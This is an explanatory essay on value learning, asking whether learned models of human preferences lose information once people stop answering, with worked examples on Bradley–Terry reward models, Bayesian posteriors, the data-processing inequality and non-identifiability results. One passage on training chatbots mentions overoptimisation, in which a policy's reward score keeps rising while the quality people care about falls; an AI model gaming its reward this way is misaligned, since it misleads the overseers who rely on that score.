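# Whether Learned Models of Human Values Degrade When People Can No Longer Be Asked

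## From people's answers to a model of their values

Value learning is a branch of AI research that tries to get a system to infer what people want from evidence, instead of following a goal that a programmer has written down. The evidence is mostly people's choices, ratings, and answers to questions. Developers train chatbots this way, and researchers have done the same with simulated robots and game-playing programs. In every case people stop answering at some point, because they go home, fall ill, or die, or because it costs too much to keep asking them. The system may go on acting on what it learned from them.

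People have values, in the loose sense that they care how things turn out, and they express some of them by choosing between options or answering questions. The record is the stored answers and any context kept with them. A learning algorithm fits a value model to the record. A value model is anything that predicts or scores what people would prefer, including in cases nobody asked about. The policy is the rule or network that picks the system's actions. Day to day, it gets information about people's values only from the value model.

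*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that learns what people want from their choices between video clips, and tests it on Atari games and simulated robots. One robot learned to do backflips, which almost anyone can recognise but which are hard to define in a formula. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A database stored both clips and the choice. If the person called the clips equally good, the choice was recorded as an even split. If the person couldn't compare them, the pair was left out, so that answer was lost. A neural network learned from the database to score the robot's behaviour, and the robot's policy trained by trial and error to raise that score. The backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

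The scoring network was needed because this kind of trial-and-error training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to judge all of it would be too expensive. Christiano and colleagues used human judgements on less than 1% of what the policy did, and the network supplied the rest. The method was therefore designed from the start to work partly without people.

### Two views of a question

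Researchers in value learning ask what goal a system would have to pursue for the result to be good by people's own standards. They treat people's answers as evidence about values they can't observe directly. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed giving an agent a pool of possible goals, each with a probability that changes with the agent's experience. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay from an online forum on AI alignment, describes the most demanding version, in which a system learns an explicit function for "what humans care about" and pursues it more capably than people could. The essay assumes that the learner has unlimited computing power and can make as many human queries as it likes, even ones that place a person in a simulated world with false memories. These assumptions set aside some practical problems that return once the number of answers is limited, such as a system acting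 on the function before it has settled, or the function becoming invalid when circumstances change.

Preference elicitation is an older field, closer to economics and decision analysis, with the more modest aim of making a good choice on someone's behalf after asking as little as possible. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) notes that good and even optimal decisions do not require complete knowledge of a person's preferences, and weighs the burden of each further query against the better decision it might bring. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) measures a question's value by how much the answer is expected to improve the best recommendation, and suggests using the same measure to decide when to stop. In this field, then, it is normal for the questions to end, and harmful only if they end too early.

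### One comparison, then thousands

To learn from a choice, a system needs some account of how choices come out of values. The usual one is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option has a hidden score, and the chance that a person picks option A over option B depends only on the gap between the two scores. As *Users as Annotators* (2025) writes it out, with r for the score:

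P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose two draft replies to an email have scores of 2 and 1. The gap is 1, so the chance that a person chooses the higher-scoring draft is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. With no gap, the chance is 50%. It rises to 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3. Chess ratings work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings giving an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

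The formula assumes that people sometimes choose the worse draft. Even if the scores are exactly right, 27 answers in 100 go to the worse draft, and a learner that took every answer at face value would be wrong about those. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that the person answers at random on 10% of comparisons, so the predicted agreement cannot exceed 95%, however wide the gap in scores.

Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to estimate the gap between two drafts' scores from people's choices. Suppose 100 people compare drafts A and B, and 73 prefer A. The gap that makes this result most probable is 1. If another 100 people compare B with a third draft, C, and 73 prefer B, that gap is also 1. A's score is then 2 above C's, and the model predicts that 88% of people would choose A over C, although nobody has compared the two. The value model adds this prediction to the record of people's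 answers. The prediction depends on the assumption that a single score per draft explains everyone's choices, which the 200 answers have not tested.

A chatbot can produce far too many replies for anyone to keep a separate score for each. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a value model that takes in any prompt and reply and returns one number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the common method, in which developers take a language model already trained on large amounts of text and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single score. They then train the model on the comparisons in small batches. For each comparison, the algorithm computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the model scored the two replies 1 apart, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the higher-scored reply and 1.31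 if they chose the other. The algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a text about image generators, calls the result a "learned judge", which fits because training continues until the model's predicted win rates match the human ones in the data.

A score has meaning only relative to other scores, because comparisons reveal only differences. Adding 100 to every score would leave every predicted choice the same.

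According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a typical entry in the record holds a prompt, the reply someone preferred and the reply they rejected, though some records hold ratings, rankings or written criticism. The people who supply the entries follow instructions, work under time pressure and bring their own cultural backgrounds. Reasonable people may disagree about which reply is better, and a tired or hurried person may prefer a confident reply that is false. A reward model that matches the record perfectly reproduces all of these judgements, including those that the people who made them would take back.

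In the last step, developers use the reward model to train the policy. A language model is a policy because it gives a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the standard sequence: developers train the model on examples, collect comparisons, fit the reward model, and then adjust the language model towards higher-scoring answers. They also penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point, partly to guard against overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality that people care about falls. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. The value model is then part of the policy, which makes it harder to inspect or replace.

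### Keeping the doubt

A typical reward model gives a single score without indicating how much evidence supports it. The best-fitting score gap between two drafts is 1 whether 73 out of 100 people or 730 out of 1,000 prefer draft A, though the larger sample should leave far less doubt.

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each hypothesis about what a person values and revises the probabilities after every answer. The revised set is called the posterior. Suppose a booking system knows that a traveller's scores for the train and the plane lie 1 apart but does not know which is higher, so it starts at 50% for each. If she picks the train, the probability that she really prefers it rises to 73%. If she picks the train again, it rises to 88%, provided that her second answer is a fresh judgement and not a repeat of the first. If she picks the plane the second time, it returns to 50%. Practical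 systems assign probabilities to many more possibilities. In *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020), the unknown is a set of weights representing how much a person cares about each of several objectives, and each comparison updates the probabilities over all the possible weightings.

Christiano and colleagues used a substitute that needed less computation, training several reward models, usually three, on different random samples of the same set of comparisons. They treated disagreement among the models as a sign of uncertainty and showed people the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. Their paper calls this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

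The traveller example also shows that learning more about someone doesn't always mean serving her better. Suppose the right booking is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0. Booking blind is worth 0.5 on average and booking after one answer is worth 0.73, so the first question adds 0.23. A second question alone adds nothing. If she says "train" again, the booking stays the same, and if she says "plane", the odds are even and either booking does equally well. But either answer would change the posterior, so a method that picks questions for the information they yield, like the one in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), would still count the second question as informative. Two more questions do improve the booking, from 0.73 to 0.82, because two "plane" answers would outweigh the first "train". A rule that evaluates one question at a time misses this gain. So when a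 traveller stops replying after one answer, how much is lost depends on whether one measures knowledge of her values or the quality of her bookings, and on how many more answers she would have given.

### Ways of being unavailable

The reasons why nobody answers differ in how much of the chain they cut.

| Why nobody answers | What it cuts | Can answers resume? |
|---|---|---|
| Away for hours | Answering, for a while. The person still holds values, and may change them in the meantime. | Yes, on return |
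| Too costly to ask | Most of the answering. A few questions still reach people. | Yes, at a price |
| Incapacitated | Answering. In a coma or severe dementia it is also open to argument which values the person still holds. | Sometimes |
| Dead | Answering, and the holding of values too. Only past values remain as something to be right or wrong about. | No |

People now routinely leave AI agents to work unattended for short periods. In Digiday's *At S4 Capital's Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*, an executive at the agency Monks said that some of its coding agents had worked for 36 to 48 hours in 2026 with no one watching. But most use involves much shorter stretches. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that its coding tool, Claude Code, typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops. The most common reason for stopping, in 35%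 of cases by Claude's own classification, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. This is a way of eliciting preferences during ordinary work, and it requires someone to be there to answer.

Cost can also limit how often people are asked, which is harder to notice because they are still available. Christiano and colleagues estimated that about 5,000 comparisons cost 36 dollars in labour at the US minimum wage, while computing for the same training run cost roughly 25 dollars. With the two costs so close, they saw little to gain from cutting the number of questions much further. Judgements that need a doctor or an engineer would cost much more.

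None of the kinds of absence in the table affects the later steps. The record stays on its disk, the value model keeps its parameters, and the policy keeps acting. But the steps in the backflip experiment formed a loop: the robot's new behaviour supplied new clips, people judged those, and their judgements corrected the scores. Every kind of absence breaks that loop at the point where people see what the system now does and respond to it.

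When people stop answering, what the system has already learned may get worse, or the system may only stop improving. The case for the second is that stored comparisons do not change and a Bayesian learner keeps the same posterior until it receives new evidence, so what it has learned should not get worse. But a policy still in training reaches situations that no one has judged, and the people it serves may change. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally has to be collected throughout training rather than in one batch at the start. Informed people disagree about which happens, and about whether a good enough prediction of what someone would say could replace asking them.

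Part of the disagreement is about whether people have settled values to learn. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, a commenter objected that different life experiences would make someone a different person with different values, so no amount of watching people in simulated worlds could yield one consistent function. The essay's author replied that anyone who believes this has good reason to think no method will find a true human utility function. Another participant was more hopeful, and expected his values to cluster around the things he already considered most important, whatever order he met new arguments in.

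## What would count as losing information about values

Suppose for now that people have settled values, and that one traveller has always preferred either the train or the plane. She answered three questions about it last year, and nobody can reach her now. If the system that books her travel serves her badly, people may say that its model of her has degraded. They could mean that someone deleted her answers, that the model never captured them properly, or that she has changed her mind. Only some of these are losses of information, and information theory offers a way to tell which.

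### Uncertainty in bits

Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. For a question whose possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and its unit is the bit. If the traveller is equally likely to prefer the train or the plane, the entropy is 1 bit. If the train has a probability of 80%, the entropy is 0.72 bits, and if the train is certain, it is 0.

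Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, defines it as

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after someone learns Y. The average matters. A single answer can leave a learner less sure than before, as when a traveller who picked the train then picks the plane. But over all the answers she might give, uncertainty does not rise on average, so mutual information is never negative.

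Let V be a person's true preference, which is A or B with equal probability, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. The person answers the same question three times, and each answer is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The first answer reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so it carries 0.28 bits about V. The second adds 0.18 bits and the third 0.13, because later answers partly repeat earlier ones. The full record carries about 0.594 bits.

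All three answers agree 52% of the time, and when they do, they are right 98.5% of the time (0.512/0.520). Otherwise they split 2–1. Two opposing answers then cancel out, and the remaining one justifies 80% confidence. A model that keeps only the majority answer loses the distinction between these cases. The majority is right 89.6% of the time overall.

| What the system holds | How often this happens | Confidence in the majority answer | Uncertainty left |
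|---|---|---|---|
| A 3–0 record | 52% | 98.5% | 0.115 bits |
| A 2–1 record | 48% | 80% | 0.722 bits |
| The majority answer alone | Always | 89.6% | 0.482 bits |

The majority answer carries about 0.518 bits, roughly an eighth less than the full record. This loss makes no difference to a simple choice between A and B, because the majority answer is the best guess with or without the full record. It matters when the system can also choose to do nothing. Suppose the right ticket is worth 1, the wrong ticket is worth −9, and buying no ticket is worth 0. Buying is then worthwhile only if the system is more than 90% confident. With the full record, it buys after a 3–0 vote but not after a 2–1 vote, and gains 0.44 on average. With only the majority answer, its confidence is always 89.6%, so it never buys and gains nothing.

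### Why fitting cannot add information

Let D be the record and M a model fitted to D and to nothing else. The data-processing inequality states that

I(V;M) ≤ I(V;D)

so the model cannot carry more information about V than the record does. The condition is that V affects M only through D. Training also involves some random numbers, such as the network's starting weights, but these have no connection with V and so don't break the condition.

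Xie, in *Lecture 4*, a set of lecture slides, proves the inequality by counting the same quantity in two ways. The quantity is what the record and the model together reveal about V. If we count the record first, the total is I(V;D), because the model then adds nothing. If we count the model first, the total is I(V;M) plus whatever the record adds for someone who already has the model. The two totals must be equal:

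I(V;D) = I(V;M) + I(V;D|M)

The last term is a mutual information, so it is never negative, and the inequality follows. It is also the exact amount of information that fitting discards. In the example, it is about 0.075 bits, which is the information gained from learning whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1 once the winner is known.

The words "and to nothing else" exclude much of current practice. A reward model usually starts as a language model, and much of a language model's training text shows what people care about, so the reward model can carry more information about V than the comparisons alone provide. Recommendation systems also start with information from other sources. In *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023), a model trained beforehand supplies the probabilities for a new user, and the user's answers then revise them. The inequality still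 holds in both cases, but the limit is the information about V in all the sources combined, and the record is only one of them.

The inequality also applies before any record exists. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats feedback as a chain from a person's values to a judgement to an answer. No step can add information about the values, so the answer carries no more of it than the lower-capacity step can transmit. Cao derives a minimum error rate from this. Suppose a person might want any of 1,024 equally likely things, each needing a different response. Identifying the right one takes 10 bits. If the feedback carries 4 bits, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − (4 + 1)/10, or 50%.

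Cao concludes that more labels cannot get a learner past this limit while the capacity of the feedback stays fixed. This holds when a decision rests on one piece of feedback about one target. It doesn't hold for repeated answers about the same settled preference, because their information accumulates. The three answers above, for example, raise the total from 0.28 bits to 0.59.

### The same record a year later

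These figures depend on the starting chances, the accuracy of the answers and which answers the person gave, not on the date. If V stays the same and the file stays intact, a 3–0 record gives a posterior of 98.5% on the day the person answers, and that confidence is still justified ten years later.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse a case in which the human stops taking part. They model a game in which a human knows what she wants, a robot does not, and both receive the same reward. In one version, the two take turns during a learning phase, and the robot then acts alone in a deployment phase, with no further evidence about the reward. They prove that the robot can act optimally throughout using only the current state of the world and the robot's posterior over the reward.

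In the paper's example, a human wants some mix of paperclips and staples. A number between 0 and 1 represents how much she favours paperclips, and the robot initially treats every value as equally likely. She can make two items, and she makes two staples only if her number is below one third. After seeing her make two staples, the robot concludes that her number is between 0 and one third. It then acts as if the number were one sixth, the middle of that range, and makes 90 staples. If it worked alone for a thousand more rounds, it would have no reason to revise that estimate. The game assumes that her preference never changes, so the example shows what happens when she is absent, but not what happens if her preference changes.

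### When a summary can replace the record

A sufficient statistic is a summary that carries as much information about V as the full record. If a system keeps one, deleting the record loses no information about V. In the three-answer example, the majority answer alone is not sufficient, but the number of answers for A and for B is. Given a 2–1 split, the three possible orders are equally likely whether V is A or B, so the order adds no information about V.

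A posterior is sufficient too, if the system has calculated it correctly. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) calls it a lossless summary, because an agent that keeps only the posterior can perform as well as one that keeps its whole history. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that during deployment the robot needs even less, only the average of the reward functions it still considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. But if the human came back, the robot would also need to know how spread out the possibilities were, to judge how far a new answer should move its estimate.

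A summary is sufficient only under a particular account of how people answer. Suppose someone later finds that the first of the three questions was badly worded, so that the first answer was right only 60% of the time. The record A, A, B now justifies 60% confidence in A, while B, A, A justifies 91%, even though both give a count of 2–1. Anyone who kept the three answers in order can correct the estimate, which is impossible from the count alone. Researchers still revise their accounts of how people answer, which is a practical reason to keep the original answers.

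Neural reward models rarely meet even the basic standard. Their scores don't show how much evidence they are based on, and pooling many people's answers into one score hides who disagreed with whom.

Single scores can't represent some patterns of preference. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three replies. The first beats the second two-thirds of the time, the second beats the third two-thirds of the time, and the third beats the first two-thirds of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the preferred reply in each pair must score 0.69 higher than the other. But the gaps between three scores must add up to zero around the circle, and these add up to 2.08. The best-fitting single-score model gives all three replies the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, so its predictions lose the whole pattern.

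A reward model can also lose information when it turns each reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before scoring it. Two replies with the same embedding get the same score, even if people clearly prefer one of them. Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's avoidable error is exactly the sum of two parts, one from replies that the embedding merges and one from preferences that no single score can express. A more detailed embedding reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it separates more replies and so exposes more circular preferences. In their experiments, which included people's preferences among jokes, types of sushi and chatbot answers, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. So a larger network would not by itself allow a single-score model to preserve all the information in people's preferences.

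*Descriptive History Representations* (2025) suggests judging a summary of a history by listing the questions it has to answer. For a recommendation system, these might include which of two items a user would prefer and whether she would accept a given recommendation. The summary is not sufficient for that purpose if a question on the list can be answered from the history but not from the summary.

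### Five events that people call degradation

A system loses information about V when less can be learned about V from everything it still holds. By that definition, most of what people call degradation is not information loss.

| What happened | Test | Is it information loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deleted or corrupted the record | Check whether anything the system still holds can restore it | Yes, unless a copy or a sufficient summary survives |
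| Fitting discarded detail | Check whether the record still helps someone who already has the model | From the model, yes. From the system, only if the record is gone too |
| The model errs on new cases | Fit a better learner to the same record and see if the errors shrink | No, if they shrink: the error is recoverable |
| Nobody asked further questions | Estimate how much the next answer would have reduced uncertainty | No: the system never had this information |
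| The people changed | Compare the model with their values when they answered, and with their values now | No: the record is as informative as before about their earlier values |

Silent corruption can lose more information than deletion. Erasing one of the three answers reduces the information from 0.594 bits to 0.461. If a fault instead has a 10% chance of reversing each stored answer, and the learner allows for this, the three answers carry only 0.417 bits. The fault reverses an average of only 0.3 of the three answers, but nobody can tell which from the file alone. Comparing the file with a backup would show both kinds of damage.

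When a model discards detail from people's answers, another team can still extract it as long as the record of those answers exists. The detail is permanently lost only when someone deletes the record, as a developer might delete the comparisons after training to save space or protect privacy.

Fitting a different model to the same record tests whether errors on new cases come from information missing from that record. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compared two assumptions using 1,812 choices that people had made between short stretches of behaviour. The usual assumption is that people prefer the stretch that collects more reward. The alternative is that they judge how far each stretch falls short of the best available behaviour. On choices held back from fitting, the usual assumption had an average penalty of 0.62 and the alternative 0.57, where lower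 is better and pure guessing scores 0.69. Both models were fitted to the same answers, so the improvement came entirely from a better account of how people chose.

If a refit reduces the errors, the record contained the correction. If it doesn't, the test is inconclusive, because a better learner may still find the correction, or the record may never have contained it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an example of a record that lacks the needed information. If every rejected reply in the record is obviously bad, a reward model may learn to avoid crude faults but learn nothing about subtle truthfulness. Later errors about truthfulness would not mean that the system had lost information.

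A model can also become a poor fit because the cases have changed. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when preferences don't match the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the best-fitting reward model depends on which outputs people compared. A model fitted to an old policy's replies may therefore no longer be the best fit for a new policy's replies, even though people's answers haven't changed. Giving some of the old comparisons more weight can correct part of this error.

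Researchers measure forgone information the same way. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) describes the standard method, which is to ask the question whose answer has the highest mutual information with the unknown reward and so should reduce the entropy of the posterior most. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) still chooses questions this way. In the three-answer example, a fourth answer would have added about 0.097 bits. The amount also depends on how easy the question is to answer well, which is why *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) looks for questions that people find easy. If a better question raised accuracy from 80% to 90%, one answer would carry 0.53 bits, nearly as much as all three of the original answers. Whether the extra bits would have been worth collecting depends on the decisions they could change.

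If people change, the old record still carries 0.594 bits about what they valued when they answered. It may carry less about what they value now, and by the same inequality it cannot carry more, provided that the old answers are related to present values only through past ones. The test requires finding out what people value today, so when they are absent, the system may be unable to tell an accurate model from an outdated one.

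### Information that nobody can extract

A practical developer might object that the strict definition overstates what anyone could learn from the record, because mutual information counts everything that a learner with unlimited computing power could work out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with encrypted messages. Someone with unlimited computing power could break the encryption, so by this measure the encrypted text carries as much information about an opponent's plans as the plain text does, even though it is useless to anyone who can't break the encryption.

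The objection also applies to reward models. Different records generally produce different weights, so someone with unlimited computing power might be able to reconstruct much of the record from a network's weights. Fitting might then have discarded very little by the strict measure. But a developer who has only today's methods and the model's scores can't recover most of the record.

Xu and colleagues respond with a second measure, which depends on who is doing the predicting. They specify the set of prediction methods that the learner can use. The usable information in D about V is then

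I_F(D → V) = H_F(V) − H_F(V|D)

where F is that set of methods. H_F(V) is the lowest average penalty that any method in F achieves without seeing the record, and H_F(V|D) is the lowest with it. The penalty is the one that developers use to train reward models, applied here to predictions of V. If F contains every possible method, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If F contains only simple methods, it can be much lower. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about the internal representations of neural networks, which may contain a great deal of information in a form that a simple model cannot use.

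Unlike mutual information, usable information can rise without new data, for example when the messages are decrypted or the learner improves. Suppose a booking system stores all three answers, but its software can use only the winning option. Upgrading the software to count the votes raises the usable information from 0.518 to 0.594 bits. A system that stored only the winner stays at 0.518 bits whatever software it runs. The objection is right that the two systems perform identically before the upgrade, but only the system that stored all three answers can improve.

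The 1,812 human choices show the same kind of gain in real data. With penalties converted to bits, the model using the usual assumption improved on guessing by about 0.1 bits per choice, and the model using the better assumption by about 0.18. These figures measure how well the models predict people's choices, which is easier to check than how well they capture the values behind those choices.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that computation can create information for a learner with limited computing power. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that became better than any human at board games by playing against itself, without studying human games. By older measures of information it learned almost nothing, because everything it discovered followed from short rules. They propose a measure of how much structure a limited learner extracts from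 data. They also show that order can matter to such a learner, since language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse, although the total information is the same.

A system could to some extent improve its model of people's values by doing more computing on their old answers, as the refitted choices show. But three answers that are each right 80% of the time do not determine V. More computing can bring a weak learner up to the 0.594 bits in those answers, and the other 0.406 bits would have to come from another source, such as a fourth answer or other evidence about the person. This limit did not apply to AlphaZero, because the rules of a board game determine who has won every possible game, so it could find out how good a move was without asking anyone.

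## What the stored answers never settled

Another answer helps only if it bears on what is still uncertain, and sometimes no number of further answers does. Suppose a man picks tea over coffee every morning for a year, then has a stroke and can no longer communicate. A care robot has a record of his 365 choices and must decide what to bring him.

The same file could have come from a man who likes tea, which is the obvious explanation, from one who dislikes tea but always picks what he likes least, or from one who picks tea out of habit, whatever he enjoys.

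| How he chooses | What he thinks of tea | What the record holds | What to bring him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks what he likes most | Prefers it to coffee | Tea, 365 times | Tea |
| Picks what he likes least | Likes it less than coffee | Tea, 365 times | Coffee |
| Picks out of habit | Could be anything | Tea, 365 times | Unknown |

Few people would take seriously the possibility that the man picks what he likes least, but the record doesn't rule it out. Suppose, leaving habit aside, that the robot's designers assume 95% of people pick what they like most and 5% pick what they like least. If tea and coffee start out as equally likely favourites, the probability that he prefers tea is 95% after he picks it on the first morning. It is still 95% after 365 mornings of tea, and a longer record would not change it, because the figure comes from the designers' assumption about people.

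### Any behaviour fits any values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by two hidden parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores every action in every situation. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's good sense, biases and habits. The proof assumes the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, which is more than any real record could hold. The learner must infer both the planner and the reward function from that behaviour.

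"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because one such planner produces the behaviour regardless of the reward, as a creature of habit does. Spoken answers are behaviour too, so asking a man whether he likes tea would help only a learner that already assumes he answers sincerely. Whatever a learner without assumptions does, some reward function compatible with the observed behaviour makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible.

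When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. But "he scores a point for doing whatever he in fact does, and he maximises points" adds only a line or two to that program, so it is among the shortest explanations available, even though it gives no useful information about what he would want in any other sense. Reversing both parts, so that he loses a point for whatever he does and tries to lose points, adds little more than two minus signs, so a preference for short explanations cannot separate a person's values from their exact opposites.

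Armstrong and Mindermann argue, as a conjecture, that the explanation most people would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify how far each bias distorts each kind of choice. The theorem also holds only for a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest to write.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that learning what people want is impossible. People constantly judge each other's preferences and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that, given a small set of them, a system could learn the rest from data. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give as examples that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults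 is probably angry, and that moral values matter more than tastes. They think the full list would be too complex to write out by hand. They expect developers to work by trial and error instead, adding an assumption, letting the system learn, watching what it does and correcting it.

The reply works for the tea drinker, since one mild assumption takes the robot from 50% to 95%. It is weaker where people interpret each other's behaviour differently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. This gap exists even when people can still be asked. But correcting assumptions by trial and error requires people who can see the result and object. After they have gone, the system keeps whatever assumptions its developers had reached.

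### When the ambiguity matters

Even if developers make the usual assumption that people choose according to hidden scores with some random error, many sets of scores, or reward functions, may still fit an unlimited record of choices. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat this ambiguity as harmless for a given task if every reward function that would have produced the same record also gives the same result in that task. For example, adding 100 to the score of every chatbot reply is harmless when the task is to choose the best reply, because the ranking doesn't change.

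The same change can fail the test when the system controls how long a task lasts. Suppose a robot loses a point for every step it takes before reaching a goal, so it does best by hurrying. Add 2 to the reward for every step, and it gains a point each time, so it does best by never arriving. If people only compared clips of equal length, the extra points cancelled out and their answers could not reveal the difference. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, which argues for a rival approach, reports that the usual one performed catastrophically in simple games of this kind without a stopgap that the paper proposes.

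Risk can also leave the right decision open, even with unlimited perfect answers about which outcomes people prefer. In a simplified form of an example from that paper, a system can do nothing, worth 0, or take a gamble that wins or loses with equal probability. A loss is worth −1. The system should gamble if a win is worth 1.1, but not if it is worth 0.9. People who never make mistakes will give the same answers in both cases, preferring winning to doing nothing and doing nothing to losing.

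How often people make mistakes can show how far apart two options' scores are. If people err as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, they pick the win over doing nothing 75% of the time when it is worth 1.1 and 71% of the time when it is worth 0.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that such noisy comparisons reveal more about the scores than error-free ones. They warn that this result requires unlimited data and errors that follow the formula exactly. Telling 75% from 71% takes several hundred answers to the same question, and few records contain that many.

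A different account of how people judge would also close the gap. In the account that better fitted the 1,812 human choices described earlier, people judge a clip by its regret (how far it falls short of the best behaviour) instead of its return (total reward). For example, one clip might show a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another a car scraping the wall while escaping a crash. The first car has lost no points so far, so its clip ranks higher by return. The escape ranks higher by regret, and most viewers would probably prefer it too. For the gamble, judging by regret means judging whether gambling was a wise decision, and one error-free answer is enough to settle that.

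The paper proves that unlimited comparisons always identify the best behaviour if people choose by regret, but not always if they choose by return. In 100 randomly generated delivery games with simulated answers, the regret account led to near-optimal behaviour more often at every sample size. With real choices from 50 people, regret did so more often in smaller samples, but both accounts always produced near-optimal behaviour from about 180 choices or more. A poor theory of how people choose therefore did little harm in this game once the sample was large. The proof assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less likely outside their own expertise.

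Some gaps in what a system knows about a person's values do no harm until the world changes. Suppose a woman takes a ferry to work instead of the bus, and the ferry docks at the north or the south pier equally often. Her choice shows that the ferry is worth more to her than the bus on average. If the bus is worth 4 and the ferry averages 5, the north pier might be worth 10 and the south pier 0, or the other way round. As long as the ferry uses both piers equally, a system can book it for her without knowing which pier she prefers. If the ferry then docks only at the north pier, the trip is worth either 10 or 0, and the system can't tell which from her past choices.

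Skalse and colleagues prove that scores learned from watching someone's behaviour can take essentially any value wherever a new environment works differently from the old one. If that person were still reachable, developers could ask what they value there. Skalse and colleagues suggest narrowing the possibilities by combining behaviour from several environments, but developers can collect that behaviour only while people are still there to be observed.

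### What the choice leaves out

Xing (2026) points out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that people may split almost evenly between two options that differ greatly in value if the difference is hard to notice, as when a chatbot's reply is fluent but subtly misleading. The usual method would rate such options about equally good. In Xing's model, the choice depends on a default tendency, such as a liking for familiar formats, plus the true difference in value multiplied by the attention people pay to it. With no default tendency, a true difference of 2 with an attention of 0.1 produces the same 55% majority as a difference of 0.2 with an attention of 1. Xing proves that value, attention and default cannot in general be separated using stored choices alone.

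Varying attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority picks the better reply in every pair. Suppose reply A is best, then B, then C, and 100 people compare each pair. B's advantage over C is obvious, so 73 people choose B. A's advantages are harder to see, so it beats B and C by only 55 to 45 each. A wins 110 of its 200 comparisons and B wins 118, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would only increase the system's confidence in the wrong order.

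Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the replies of two language models, and found circular patterns larger than chance would explain. Uneven attention could produce these patterns, but so could preferences that really are circular, and the finding does not show which is responsible.

One remedy is to store how long each answer took. Psychologists often model a decision as evidence that builds up until it reaches a threshold for one option. The larger the gap in value, the faster it gets there. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use this model to derive a simple relation:

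gap in scores = average choice / (2 × average response time)

In the model, people choose the better of two options 95% of the time when the gap in value is 3, and 99% of the time when it is 5. The two gaps would look much the same in a record of twenty answers. But the average response time is about a third shorter at the larger gap (0.099 rather than 0.151, in the model's own units), so a system that also has the response times can tell the gaps apart more easily.

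Sun and colleagues go further. They describe adapting to a new person from choices alone as fundamentally impossible, even with unlimited data, and say that response times restore identifiability. Their impossibility proof concerns a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, that has to decode everyone's choices with one fixed linear rule. It does not show that the choices lack the information, and Skalse and colleagues prove that under the same Bradley–Terry formula, unlimited noisy comparisons can reveal the gaps in value between options. Response times add usable information, which a limited learner can extract from fewer answers.

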